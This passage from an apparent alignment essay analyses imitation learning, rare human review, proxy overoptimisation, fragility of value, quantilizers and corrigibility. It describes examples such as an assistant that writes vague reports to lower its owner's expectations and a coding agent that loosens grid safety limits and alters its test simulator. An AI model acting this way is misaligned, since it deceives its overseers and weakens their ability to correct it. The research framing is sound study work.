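More records of the expert may not help. In one test by Ross and colleagues, a program learned to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a human driver on a track that floats in space. More laps of human driving did not improve its steering, because the laps were all alike and rarely showed the driver getting back to the middle from the edge. In a Mario game, the expert always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, and the imitator often got stuck right against them.

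Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples:

1. Train an imitator on the expert's records.
2. Let the imitator act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and repeat.

After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart never fell off the track. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, it still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The owner of the firm would do the equivalent by reviewing cases that the assistant's own decisions had led to, including the demand for payment in advance, and saying what she would do about them.

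If the imitator has error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations its own decisions lead to, its extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a phone call and a corrected payment can fix a mistake, $u$ might be 3, and the earlier example gives 0.03 instead of 1. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ if one missed payment permanently loses the firm its main supplier, and the guarantee is then no better than before.

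DAgger also requires that the imitator be able to learn a rule that does well across all the situations DAgger collects, and that the expert have useful answers for them. An owner who has never fallen out with a supplier may not know how to repair a quarrel that her assistant started. Robotics researchers still rely on the method, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls it a standard way to reduce compounding errors.

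### Why the bound is often too pessimistic

The quadratic bound multiplies the error rate per step by $T$ to get an upper limit on the chance of any mistake in a run. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) bounds that chance directly. This is possible with logarithmic loss because summing the loss over all the steps amounts to fitting the probability of the whole run.

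When an expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the chance that an imitator departs from the expert anywhere in a run has an upper bound that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of recorded runs, however long the runs are. This requires that the imitator can represent the expert's rule exactly and uses one rule throughout, instead of learning a separate one for each step. If each step can cost up to 1, the bound on the total extra cost then grows in proportion to the number of steps, $T$, rather than to $T^2$. Ross and Bagnell's bound remains correct for a given error rate per step, but a good training method gets more evidence from longer runs, so that rate need not stay the same as the runs lengthen.

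Foster and colleagues tested whether the gap between imitator and expert widens over longer runs. It did not noticeably widen for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, but it did in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the expert's rule, which becomes more complex as the strings of brackets get longer.

Language models give similar results on short mathematical tasks. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model into an expert, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the expert's answers. The copy matched the expert. Having the expert assess the copy's own attempts, roughly as DAgger would, made the copy neither more accurate nor quicker to train.

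Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, no interactive method can do better in general when labelling is measured by the number of runs the expert labels. This result depends on counting whole runs. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual answers instead. Their version of DAgger asks the expert about one randomly chosen situation from each run. They prove that it needs less labelling than plain imitation when mistakes are easy to recover from and getting an answer takes little more effort than recording a decision. On several simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps, it did as well or better with half as many labels.

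Christiano's coin flip also selects situations that the system itself has reached, so his occasional questions are the kind that Li and Zhang found informative, provided there are enough of them.

### When long runs are still a problem

The optimistic theorem assumes a consistent expert, but the owner may approve a bill on Monday and refuse the same bill on Friday. For inconsistent experts, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of recorded runs needed grows with $T^2$ in the worst case, and that asking questions doesn't remove the problem. Growth is closer to linear if no single decision can change the final outcome much.

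The owner may also want an assistant that does better than her records. Suppose she slips on 5% of decisions because she is tired, and wants the assistant to learn what she would have decided when alert. The chance that a record of 100 decisions contains no slips is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an imitator learns only from such records, the number it needs can grow exponentially with their length. If it can also ask about situations it has reached itself, the number grows only polynomially, even though the answers contain slips too. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from interaction when the imitator only had to match its expert, imperfections included.

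Asking works here because repeated answers let the imitator identify the most common one. When the imitator doesn't know how often the expert makes mistakes, the guarantee of Sriraman and colleagues holds only if the right answer remains more common than any particular wrong one. For a choice between approving and refusing, this means fewer than half of the answers can be mistakes. If the owner wrongly approves nine in ten courier bills at half past five, asking her about more of them at that hour will lead the imitator to treat approval as the right answer.

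Errors can also compound again when the imitator cannot represent the expert's rule. For example, an assistant might have no way to represent its owner's feud with the firm that cheated her sister. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare the rule such an imitator learns with the best rule it can represent. Even if the best rule is nearly right over a whole run, standard training can pick a rule whose discrepancy is larger by a factor proportional to $T$, the number of steps. Ignoring constants, a discrepancy of 0.001 could become 0.1 over 100 steps. They prove that every training objective that adds up losses step by step has this weakness, including those that interactive methods use. The records contain enough information to avoid the problem, but the estimator that extracts this information is impractical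 to compute.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, plain imitation fell well short when the expert was a much stronger model that the student could not represent. Their theoretical analysis shows a similar weakness even in one-step tasks, so compounding errors cannot fully explain it. Some of what looks like accumulated error in a long task may have been present from the first decision.

Small errors can add up faster when actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study systems in which any disturbance quickly dies away by itself. They construct cases where the error of a simple, smooth imitator still grows exponentially with the length of the run, relative to its error on the expert's data. In these cases, the expert's data fit two possible systems, and a correction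 that stabilises one destabilises the other. In a simulation of one such case, doing nothing eventually performed better than every learned controller. More varied demonstrations can prevent this problem, and so can controllers that commit to several actions at a time. An assistant that approves or refuses invoices is safe from it, but one that sets amounts and dates may not be.

These theorems show what makes long runs dangerous, but they don't predict how soon a particular assistant will go wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on language-model agents that carry out long tasks. It lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict how reliable such agents are.

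### What rare consultation can detect

Under Christiano's scheme, a real person answers 0.001% of the time. Suppose the assistant's decision differs from the owner's in 1% of cases. The chance that a given decision both differs and comes up for review is

$$0.00001 \times 0.01 = 10^{-7}$$

so she sees one divergence per 10 million decisions, while 99,999 others go past unseen. At 50 decisions a working day, that takes about 800 years.

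On Arbital, Christiano suggests that many similar systems could share the answers. A thousand firms with the same assistant would together see a divergence about every ten months. Sharing helps if the assistant makes the same kind of mistake everywhere, such as overpaying couriers, but the assistant is unlikely to learn anything about the sister's feud from other owners' answers.

A single divergence from human judgement is weak evidence that a system predicts badly, since even a good predictor sometimes diverges. Reviewers would need to give roughly 400 answers before the difference between a 2% and a 1% divergence rate stood out from chance. If they review only 0.001% of decisions, the system will have made 40 million decisions by then. At that review rate, a single disastrous payment would almost certainly go unreviewed.

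Large and frequent errors are easier to catch. A system that is wrong half the time produces a visible divergence every 200,000 decisions, or every ten months across 20 firms. The scheme therefore suits the conspicuous bad predictions that Christiano expects, but it is a poor defence against the slow accumulation of errors that Yudkowsky described. The obvious fix is to consult the owner more often. If the system consults her on 1% of decisions, she answers one question every two working days and sees a divergence about every ten months in her own firm.

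### Asking when the predictor is unsure

The assistant could also choose which payments to ask about. Suppose it marks 2% of payments as doubtful, and these contain half of all its divergences. If it asks about every doubtful payment, the owner gets one question a working day, and a quarter of her answers reveal a divergence, or about one every four working days.

The other half are among the payments the assistant is sure about, and only random checks can find them. The owner's answers to these checks also need to be recorded separately from her answers about doubtful payments. If she refuses a quarter of the doubtful payments, that isn't her refusal rate for payments in general.

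To know when to ask the owner, the assistant has to distinguish its own ignorance from her inconsistency. It can keep several explanations of her past decisions that all fit reasonably well. For each possible answer, it takes the lowest probability that any explanation gives. It adds these figures together and asks her with the remaining probability. If one explanation gives approval a 98% chance and another gives it 60%, the lowest figures are 60% for approving and 2% for refusing, so it asks 38% of the time. If both put approval at 50%, no probability remains for asking, and the assistant tosses a coin because both explanations imply that she could go either way.

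The imitator in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's theorem decides when to query its demonstrator in roughly this way, and it queries less often as its explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour come to agree.

For this remedy to work, one of the explanations has to be right. If none of them includes the feud, they may all imply with high confidence that the owner would approve the new supplier, and the assistant won't ask. Keeping a wide enough set of explanations may take a lot of computing power for a large model. The owner also has to answer before the payment goes out, which brings back some of the delay that prediction was meant to remove. Finally, an explanation that was right may become wrong if the owner's standards change.

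### When the owner's own judgement moves

The assistant can also change the owner's judgement, which we have so far treated as fixed, by influencing what she sees and gets used to. If she accepts a 2% rise in the courier's price every quarter, because each looks small beside the last bill, the price is 49% higher after five years. The assistant has predicted each approval correctly, so consulting her at random reveals no divergence, the assistant has no reason to doubt its predictions, and DAgger would collect only approvals.

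To describe this as an error, one has to say which of her standards count. Write $\theta_t$ for her standards in quarter $t$ and $r(a,\theta)$ for how highly she rates an action $a$ when she holds standards $\theta$. The assistant's action can affect the standards she holds next:

$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, a_t)$$

If we rate all the assistant's actions by her original standards, $\theta_0$, it has failed, because by those standards she would have refused the final price. But standards can change for good reasons. Perhaps every courier has raised prices, or she has learned that this is the only one that doesn't lose parcels. An assistant tied to $\theta_0$ would ignore these reasons and keep enforcing standards she gave up years ago.

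Rating everything by her final standards has the opposite defect, since any change in her that makes the assistant look good raises its rating. It could score well by making her easy to please.

Using her standards at the time, $\theta_t$, as a compromise can reward the assistant for lowering them. A system does this by default if it collects her ratings as it goes. Suppose honest reports get 7 out of 10 each quarter, or 70 over ten quarters. If the assistant instead writes vague reports for two quarters, she rates those at 5, then expects less and gives it 9 for each of the remaining eight, for a total of 82. An assistant that adds up ratings over the whole period would choose the second course, even with a perfect model of how she will respond. Better prediction makes the problem worse, because the assistant has to foresee the change in her standards to plan for it.

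An assistant that looks only one quarter ahead would take the 7, which counts in favour of Christiano's act-based agents. But a short outlook doesn't prevent unplanned influence, such as the rising courier price. It may also fail during development. If a company tests two versions of the assistant for ten quarters and keeps the one with the higher total, it will pick the version that lowered the owner's expectations, even though neither version was planning anything.

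One way to check for such influence is to ask someone who hasn't been exposed to it. The owner's business partner, who last saw a courier bill five years ago, could review the current one. If he objects and she doesn't, something has changed her standards, and they can discuss the reasons. If she points to the lost parcels, he may well agree with her. If her only reason is that the last bill was nearly as high, the assistant should probably stop treating her approval of the next bill as permission.

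## What theory says about a model that covers only some human values

The assistant's model leaves out the owner's refusal to deal with the firm that cheated her sister. Any predictor is likely to have gaps like this, since nobody can list everything a person cares about. Christiano's case requires that the values a predictor represents are enough to rule out the worst results. Yudkowsky had already given a reason to doubt this in 2009, when he argued that human value is fragile. If a powerful system shapes the future using an almost complete account of what people care about, the one missing part may make that future worthless.

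He thought several omissions could do this, though not that every one would. A system that modelled pleasure but not boredom might fill the future with a single ideal experience, repeated forever. One that left out contact with reality might put everyone inside a machine that gives them pleasant illusions. One that left out consciousness might build a thriving civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

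In each example, the system optimises very hard for the values it has. A missing value does much less damage in an assistant that can only approve or refuse invoices. Mathematical models help show what changes when the system optimises harder.

### Omitted values when resources are limited

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of $L$ numbers, called attributes, each measuring something a person cares about. The person's utility rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so not every combination of values is possible, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The system has a proxy for this utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and it changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

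Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of them were still above its minimum. The system could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, so the process would not have settled.

One example of the model is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

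Suppose the system begins with a simple chronological ranking worth (1, 1, 7, 7), and that no attribute can fall below zero. If it raises the first two attributes equally and lowers the other two equally, it passes through these states:

| State | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

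Optimising the incomplete proxy helps users at first, and they are no worse off than at the start until the proxy reaches 14 out of a possible 14.1. The last step to the maximum leaves them worse off because it gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being, a loss of 2, to gain 0.14 in revenue and engagement.

In this example, an incomplete proxy can still improve the total. A proxy that covered three of the four attributes would end at 17.3, which is better than the start, and one that covered a single attribute would end at 10. The result also depends on the starting point. From (1, 1, 1, 1), which is worth 4, the two-attribute proxy would raise the total to 14.1.

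These results assume that utility is the sum of the attributes. If it were their product, the starting state would be worth 49 and (5, 5, 5, 5) would be worth 625, but optimizing any proxy that left out an attribute would end with zero utility. Yudkowsky's examples are closer to a product. An ideal experience that repeats forever has lost only one thing, but few people would say it keeps three quarters of its value. The fragility claim therefore depends partly on whether more of one value can make up for the loss of another, or whether some values are necessary for the rest to be worth anything.

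### Losses without a limit

With a floor at zero, the recommender can do only limited harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited harm. Any proxy that omits something will eventually take utility below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable.

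A small case shows how the loss arises. Suppose the owner cares about prompt payment $a$ and suppliers' goodwill $b$, her utility is $a+b$, and the limit on resources is

$$e^a + e^b \le 2$$

She starts with both at zero. A system that maximises only $a$ can never get it above $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however much goodwill it sacrifices. But each further sacrifice still raises $a$ slightly, so the system keeps going. If goodwill can fall to −10, she ends with a utility of about −9.3, and if it can fall to −100, about −99.3.

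Given some technical conditions, diminishing returns are enough to produce this result. As an attribute grows, further increases add less and less utility for the resources they take. If the owner could always exchange goodwill for promptness at one to one, no amount of optimisation would make her worse off. Diminishing returns are common in everyday life, so the condition is plausible. How far the omitted attributes can fall is a separate question with no general answer. Losing a supplier does limited damage to the firm, but some of the losses Yudkowsky had in mind would also destroy everything else of value.

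### Changing the proxy as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose remedies, one of which is to forbid the system from changing any attribute that the proxy omits. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, if the proxy values its own attributes correctly. In the recommendation example, though, diversity and well-being are each at 7 and together use 98 of the 100 units of resources. Revenue and engagement are already as high as they can go, so the system would be safe but would do nothing. Designers would also have to make it preserve attributes they had failed to list.

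The other remedy is for a person to watch the state of the world and replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the system could wreck an omitted attribute for a trivial gain before anyone reacted, so the safest choice would be to turn it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system lowers an omitted attribute only when it can use the resources for the proxy. Under this assumption, the person should choose the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. At (1, 1, 7, 7), this figure is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so a proxy made of revenue and engagement is guaranteed to raise utility for a while. If the system runs down the other two evenly, the person should stop it at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four figures are equal.

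Combining the remedies works even better. In each round, the person puts the attributes that matter most and least into the proxy, and the system leaves the others unchanged. The system might first balance revenue against diversity, which takes the state to (5, 1, 5, 7), worth 18. It could then balance engagement against well-being and reach (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state, even though the proxy never covered more than half of the attributes.

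So partial coverage can be enough if somebody keeps changing what the proxy covers. That person must be able to see the attributes that the proxy omits and know how much each one matters now. The system also mustn't change the world faster than the person can respond, or interfere with the corrections, which is one reason to ask whether deference might be the one value that a partial model needs. This remedy would work poorly for a pseudo-genie, because if it predicts its owner's corrections from a model that lacks her feud, it will never predict the correction that adds the feud.

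Sceptics of the fragility claim also emphasise correction. In many arguments for fragility, an AI takes control quickly and keeps the values it has at that moment. If people can instead keep adjusting and replacing systems, the outcome depends on whether they correct errors faster than the systems gain influence. Two people who agree about how wrong a model of human values is can therefore still disagree about whether value is fragile, because one imagines a single unstoppable optimiser and the other imagines many limited systems that people constantly correct.

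### A catastrophic proxy that passes the test

A proxy can respond to every attribute and still be faulty because it is simpler than the person's actual values. According to Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Neth (2026) found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work insightful but objected that it considers too few types of proxy. Cross and colleagues examine these simpler proxies, as well as proxies that are correct almost everywhere.

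They imagine researchers who train an agent, test whether its values are close enough to human values, and then release it to optimise the world. An optimiser, in their definition, starts with some probability for each state of the world and shifts it towards states that the agent values. With no optimising power, the probabilities stay as they were. As the power grows, the expected score never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states with scores close to the highest possible. One example is

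$$P_k(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

where $p(x)$ is the starting probability of state $x$, $g(x)$ is the agent's score for it and $k$ is the optimising power.

Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it without limit takes human value to its lowest possible level. This must happen for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives every state a nonzero probability. They also define partial catastrophes, in which human value ends at or below a chosen level $\eta$.

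Their simplest theorem is about a world with finitely many states, which people score from 0 to 1. The researchers' test allows the agent to disagree with people about at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states. If people regard no state as perfect, and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test whenever

$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{\text{number of states}}$$

The proof takes the correct scores and changes one of them, giving the worst state a perfect 1.

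Cross and colleagues apply this to a railway junction where two trains meet and the agent controls two switches. People would like both trains to go straight on. A needless turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting | Human score | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

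The proxy disagrees with people on one state in four, so it passes a test that tolerates 25% disagreement. If all four settings start out equally likely, the optimiser in the formula above chooses the crash 31% of the time at $k=1$, 70% at $k=10$ and 99% at $k=50$.

Twenty two-way switches have $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible settings. To exclude every catastrophic proxy, the test would have to allow no disagreement on any setting, so the researchers would have to check all of them.

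The requirement is looser if people regard some states as perfect, because a catastrophic proxy then has to underrate every perfect state as well as overrate the worst one. If running both trains straight scored 1.0 instead of 0.9, the proxy would need two errors in four to be catastrophic. A proxy with only one error could still give the crash the same top score as the perfect setting, and some optimisers would then choose the crash. This proxy falls outside the definition of catastrophic only because other optimisers would not choose the crash.

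When states vary continuously, even the strictest test can't rule out every catastrophic proxy. Cross and colleagues let the researchers choose how large a difference counts as a disagreement and how rare disagreements must be, and both thresholds can be arbitrarily small but not zero. Whatever they choose, there is a catastrophic proxy that follows human values almost everywhere but has a very narrow spike at the worst possible state. Random samples almost always miss this spike. Testing the worst state itself would exclude that proxy, but another could have its spike right beside it.

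### The right values with the wrong weights

Cross and colleagues finally consider a proxy that includes every attribute people care about and rises whenever any of them rises, but trades them off at different rates than people do. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. With a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. Some such proxies would lead the agent to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

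The result depends on the frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If the possible states are bounded, a proxy of this kind can reduce human value to some level $\eta$ exactly when a state on the frontier is that bad. A complete list of attributes therefore offers some protection, because the system will at least end on the frontier and not waste resources. Total catastrophe requires an oddly shaped set of possible states, which Cross and colleagues describe as not very natural.

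For the recommender, the worst state on the frontier has one attribute at 10 and the rest at zero, and is worth 10. A proxy that includes all four attributes but weights revenue a hundred times as heavily as each of the others would end near (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), worth 10.3. The proxy that weighted revenue and engagement equally but ignored diversity and well-being ended at 14.1. Coverage alone is therefore a poor measure of safety under strong optimisation. A reward model that covers every quality of an answer can do worse than one that misses half of them, if it gives one quality far too much weight.

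### Whether training would produce such a proxy

These theorems prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass a test but, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, not that training would produce one. Estimating that chance would require knowing how likely training is to arrive at each possible proxy. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which should make a lone spike at the worst state of the world unlikely, but turning that tendency into a probability requires further assumptions about what counts as simple.

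Sceptics also note that the usual examples of fragility involve someone writing a list and leaving something out. A person describing a face in words may forget to mention nostrils, but a model that has learned from thousands of photographs will rarely generate a face without them. Its errors are more likely to be small distortions across everything it has learned. The same could be true of a predictor that learns from a person's decisions instead of following written rules.

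A model can be accurate on ordinary cases and still give its highest scores to nonsense. When researchers search without constraints for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they often get noisy patterns that no person would recognise. Photographs contain few such patterns, so scoring them too highly hardly affects the network's accuracy on photographs, but it matters once something searches for high scores.

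Some errors also come from the standard way of training. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a predictor that treats what a person does as a means to something else as what she wants for its own sake. For example, a business owner may hate phoning customers who are late with their payments but do it because the money usually follows. A predictor given only her choices may infer that she likes making the calls.

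Marklund and colleagues study this mistake in a world with three states. The ordinary state is worth 0 and takes a long time to leave. It leads to an unpleasant intermediate state worth −1, where the agent can stay as long as it likes or move on to a goal worth a large amount $M$. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the ordinary state. If $M$ is 100 and leaving the ordinary state takes 100 steps on average, a full cycle takes an average of 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

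Suppose the proxy is correct except that it scores the intermediate state at 5 instead of −1, because good things usually follow from it. Under the proxy, the cycle scores about 1.03 per step and staying in the intermediate state scores 5. The agent therefore stays there forever, which in the firm's case means phoning customers and never collecting the money. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst result possible.

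Marklund and colleagues prove that the usual method of fitting a reward model produces this confusion when people choose between single steps with the long-term consequences in mind but the method assumes they consider only immediate rewards. Unlimited data wouldn't correct the error. However, the severe result depends on two special features of the example, a goal that is hard to revisit and an unpleasant means to it that is easy to repeat. They expect similar failures in more complex settings but leave a general theorem to later work.

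### When the highest scores are mostly error

Whether training reliably produces a proxy that could exist in theory depends partly on how large the predictor's errors tend to be. Kwa and co-authors (2024), whom Cross and colleagues cite, looked for conditions under which overoptimisation becomes catastrophic when developers train a model on human feedback. Much depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict.

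Suppose a system scores many possible actions and takes the one with the highest score, where

$$\text{score} = \text{true value} + \text{error}$$

and the error is independent of the true value. If both follow a standard bell curve, half of any high score is real on average. The best-scoring of 100 actions has an expected true value of about 1.8, and the best of a million about 3.4. The predictor overrates its favourites, but searching harder still helps.

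Now suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$. Among a million actions, the largest error will be around 1,000, while the largest true value is only about 5. The action the system chooses is therefore almost certainly the one with the largest error. Its expected true value is about 0.3 when the system chooses among 100 actions, but more search eventually removes this benefit, and with a million actions the expected true value is practically zero.

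The result is an action of average value, because the error in this example is unrelated to the true value. How bad that is depends on the system's options. An average action is merely disappointing when the system picks from ordinary answers that a language model might write, but if it picks from every possible way of arranging the world, an average arrangement would probably have no people in it.

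### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines catastrophe by comparing two robots. The first acts with no information about people or its surroundings, and would probably fall over and lie there. The second is superintelligent and would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal that has nothing to do with people. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two outcomes, so in this model only a very capable system can cause a catastrophe.

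Marklund and colleagues then ask how much information about a person's values an objective must contain to avoid catastrophe. Their lower bound multiplies two quantities. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer, and the second is roughly the number of safe outcomes a designer would have to identify before finding one the system could bring about. In the simplest version of the model, suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the system must reach a safe one at least half the time, and any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable. The bound is then about four million bits, or only half a megabyte. They think the real numbers are far larger. For a coding agent that maintains business software, they suggest that describing a single outcome could take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

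The estimate relies on a strong assumption in Marklund and colleagues' main theorem, that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. A predictor of human judgement relies on the opposite assumption. Anyone who knows that the owner would hate to lose her firm through fraud can guess that she would hate to lose it through a fire. A further theorem assumes that the system generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may help little, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable or out of reach together. But if the groups are very broad, the bound becomes small. Christiano's remark that a predictor hardly needs a theory of values to predict that its user doesn't want to die amounts to a claim that some of the most important groups are broad.

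The theorems also apply only to objectives that rate outcomes, regardless of how the system achieves them. An imitator has no such objective. An approval-directed system rates actions, so the theorems don't cover it either, but if a person approves actions for their predicted results, the system's ratings would again depend on outcomes. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent for an electricity grid that earns reward for reducing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down, so the agent loosens the safety limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer could forbid each trick after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone could list them all beforehand.

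### Limiting how hard the system searches

The theorems of Cross and colleagues assume optimisation without limit. A weaker search may never reach the proxy's worst mistakes. Suppose one setting of the junction with 20 switches causes a crash that the proxy scores at 1, while every other setting scores 0.5. If all settings are equally likely at the start, the optimiser in the earlier formula needs a power of about 28 to choose the crash half the time. With only four settings, it would need about 2.2. The larger system has about 260,000 times as many settings, but the optimiser needs only about 13 times as much power.

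Nobody knows how hard future systems will optimise. Arguments for fragility often use the example of a machine that maximises one thing, such as paperclips, and always has a use for more resources. A system trained to be helpful and honest that learned slightly distorted versions of both might behave well under moderate optimisation, but it's unclear how much optimisation it would take before its behaviour stopped resembling real helpfulness and honesty. A system might also get most of what it values from a small share of the available resources and have little reason to compete for the rest.

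Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers should set a limit in any case. Even with a perfect objective, training would not produce a system that fully satisfies it, because data, network size and computing time are finite. Some gap between what developers want and what the system does is therefore certain, and developers cannot know in advance when further optimisation will make that gap seriously harmful. They move rather quickly from an unavoidable gap to a dangerous one. Stopping training early also leaves a gap, but in the recommendation example it would prevent the damage. A team that kept measuring all four attributes would see the true total peak at 20 and could stop there, much as researchers have measured overoptimisation in reward models. Watching only the proxy would not reveal the peak, because the proxy improves throughout.

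Marklund and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any amount of information about what people want, however small, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure leaves people better off than an uninformed system would. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires only that some of the best uninformed ways of acting turn out better than others. Their proof limits optimisation with a penalty for moving away from a starting policy, similar to the penalty used to train language models. The theorem shows that a suitable level of pressure exists but gives no way to find it.

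Cross and colleagues recommend research on a different kind of limit, the quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer doesn't take the action with the highest score. It picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of actions, weighted by how often some trusted source, such as the owner, would take them. If the trusted source takes an action with probability $p$, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most

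$$\frac{p}{q}$$

With $q$ at 1%, an action that the owner takes once in a million decisions can occur at most once in 10,000. The penalty in language-model training sets no such cap, because a high enough reward can outweigh it.

At the junction with 20 switches, a 1% quantilizer that starts from random settings would choose among the 10,486 highest-scoring ones. One of these causes the crash, so the quantilizer has about a one-in-10,500 chance of choosing it, whereas a maximiser would be certain to. If the quantilizer sets the switches afresh 10,000 times, though, the chance of at least one crash rises to about 61%. A larger $q$ would make it safer but less useful, since its choices would be closer to random. Starting from the settings that human signallers choose would help much more, because signallers almost never choose settings that cause a crash.

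Quantilizers protect less well against the omission of a value from the predictor altogether. Suppose 2% of the owner's past purchases were bargains that she knew would lose her some of a supplier's goodwill. If the predictor counts only the savings, those purchases may fill the entire top 1%, and a quantilizer that learned from her records would then make only purchases of that kind.

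## Whether a partial model is safe if it includes deference

The owner's assistant knows nothing about the firm that cheated her sister, but if it asks her before paying any new supplier, she can supply the missing value by saying no. Christiano's optimism about partial models rests largely on this possibility. He argued on Arbital that even a rough model of a person would predict that she wants the system to ask her what to do and not to manipulate her. A system that predicts this correctly will get help with its other mistakes.

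He pictured the possible interpretations of a person's preferences as a landscape. One interpretation is exactly right, and around it lies a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviours that all lead to the same place in the long run. Developers only have to land in the crater. They would miss it if they had a very bad model of the person or, more likely, made a serious mistake in the underlying design.

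The argument also depends on the user, because an act-based agent has only as much foresight as the person it follows. Christiano thought users could keep up if they were not too far behind their machines. It would be fine, for example, if a person took a few days to evaluate a decision an AI made in seconds. Users could take advice from other AI systems or delegate to people they trust, and the system would not take an action if nobody could understand how it helped. He meant this arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable.

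### From a crater to a basin

Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) contains the later and better-known form of the argument. He uses the word broadly, for a system that helps people check whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed and keep control of their resources. He claims that a sufficiently deferential system tends to become more deferential over time, so there is a "broad basin of attraction" around acceptable outcomes.

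Christiano contrasts this with a system that carries its own copy of its owner's values. Suppose the copy puts slightly too much weight on paying bills promptly, and the system helps to design its successor. It will want the successor to share its preferences, so it will pass on the error, and later copying errors may make it worse. A deferential system with the same mistaken idea wants its successor to share the owner's preferences, whatever they are. Even if it knows them only roughly, it knows that she would want the next version to know them better. Christiano compares developing the system with copied values to walking along a balance beam, and developing the deferential one to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

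A simple formula shows why correction matters so much. Let $e_n$ be the gap between version $n$ and what the owner wants. Each new version adds an error $d$, and the owner and the system together correct a share $c$ of the existing gap:

$$e_{n+1} = (1-c)\,e_n + d$$

If nobody corrects anything and $d$ is 1, the gap reaches 20 after 20 versions. If people correct half of the gap each time, it levels off at $d/c$, or 2. Christiano similarly expects a deferential system to keep managing gradual drift in its values, unless the drift becomes large enough to break the deference. The argument therefore holds only if $c$ stays well above zero for the errors that matter.

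### Why the system defers

A system can defer for different reasons, and some of them are fragile. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, an agent is unsure what its objective should be and treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence about that objective. Suppose the assistant thinks a payment has a 60% chance of gaining the firm $1,000 and a 40% chance of losing it $1,000. Paying without asking is worth $200 on average. If the owner would stop every bad payment and allow every good one, asking first is worth $600 on average, so the assistant asks.

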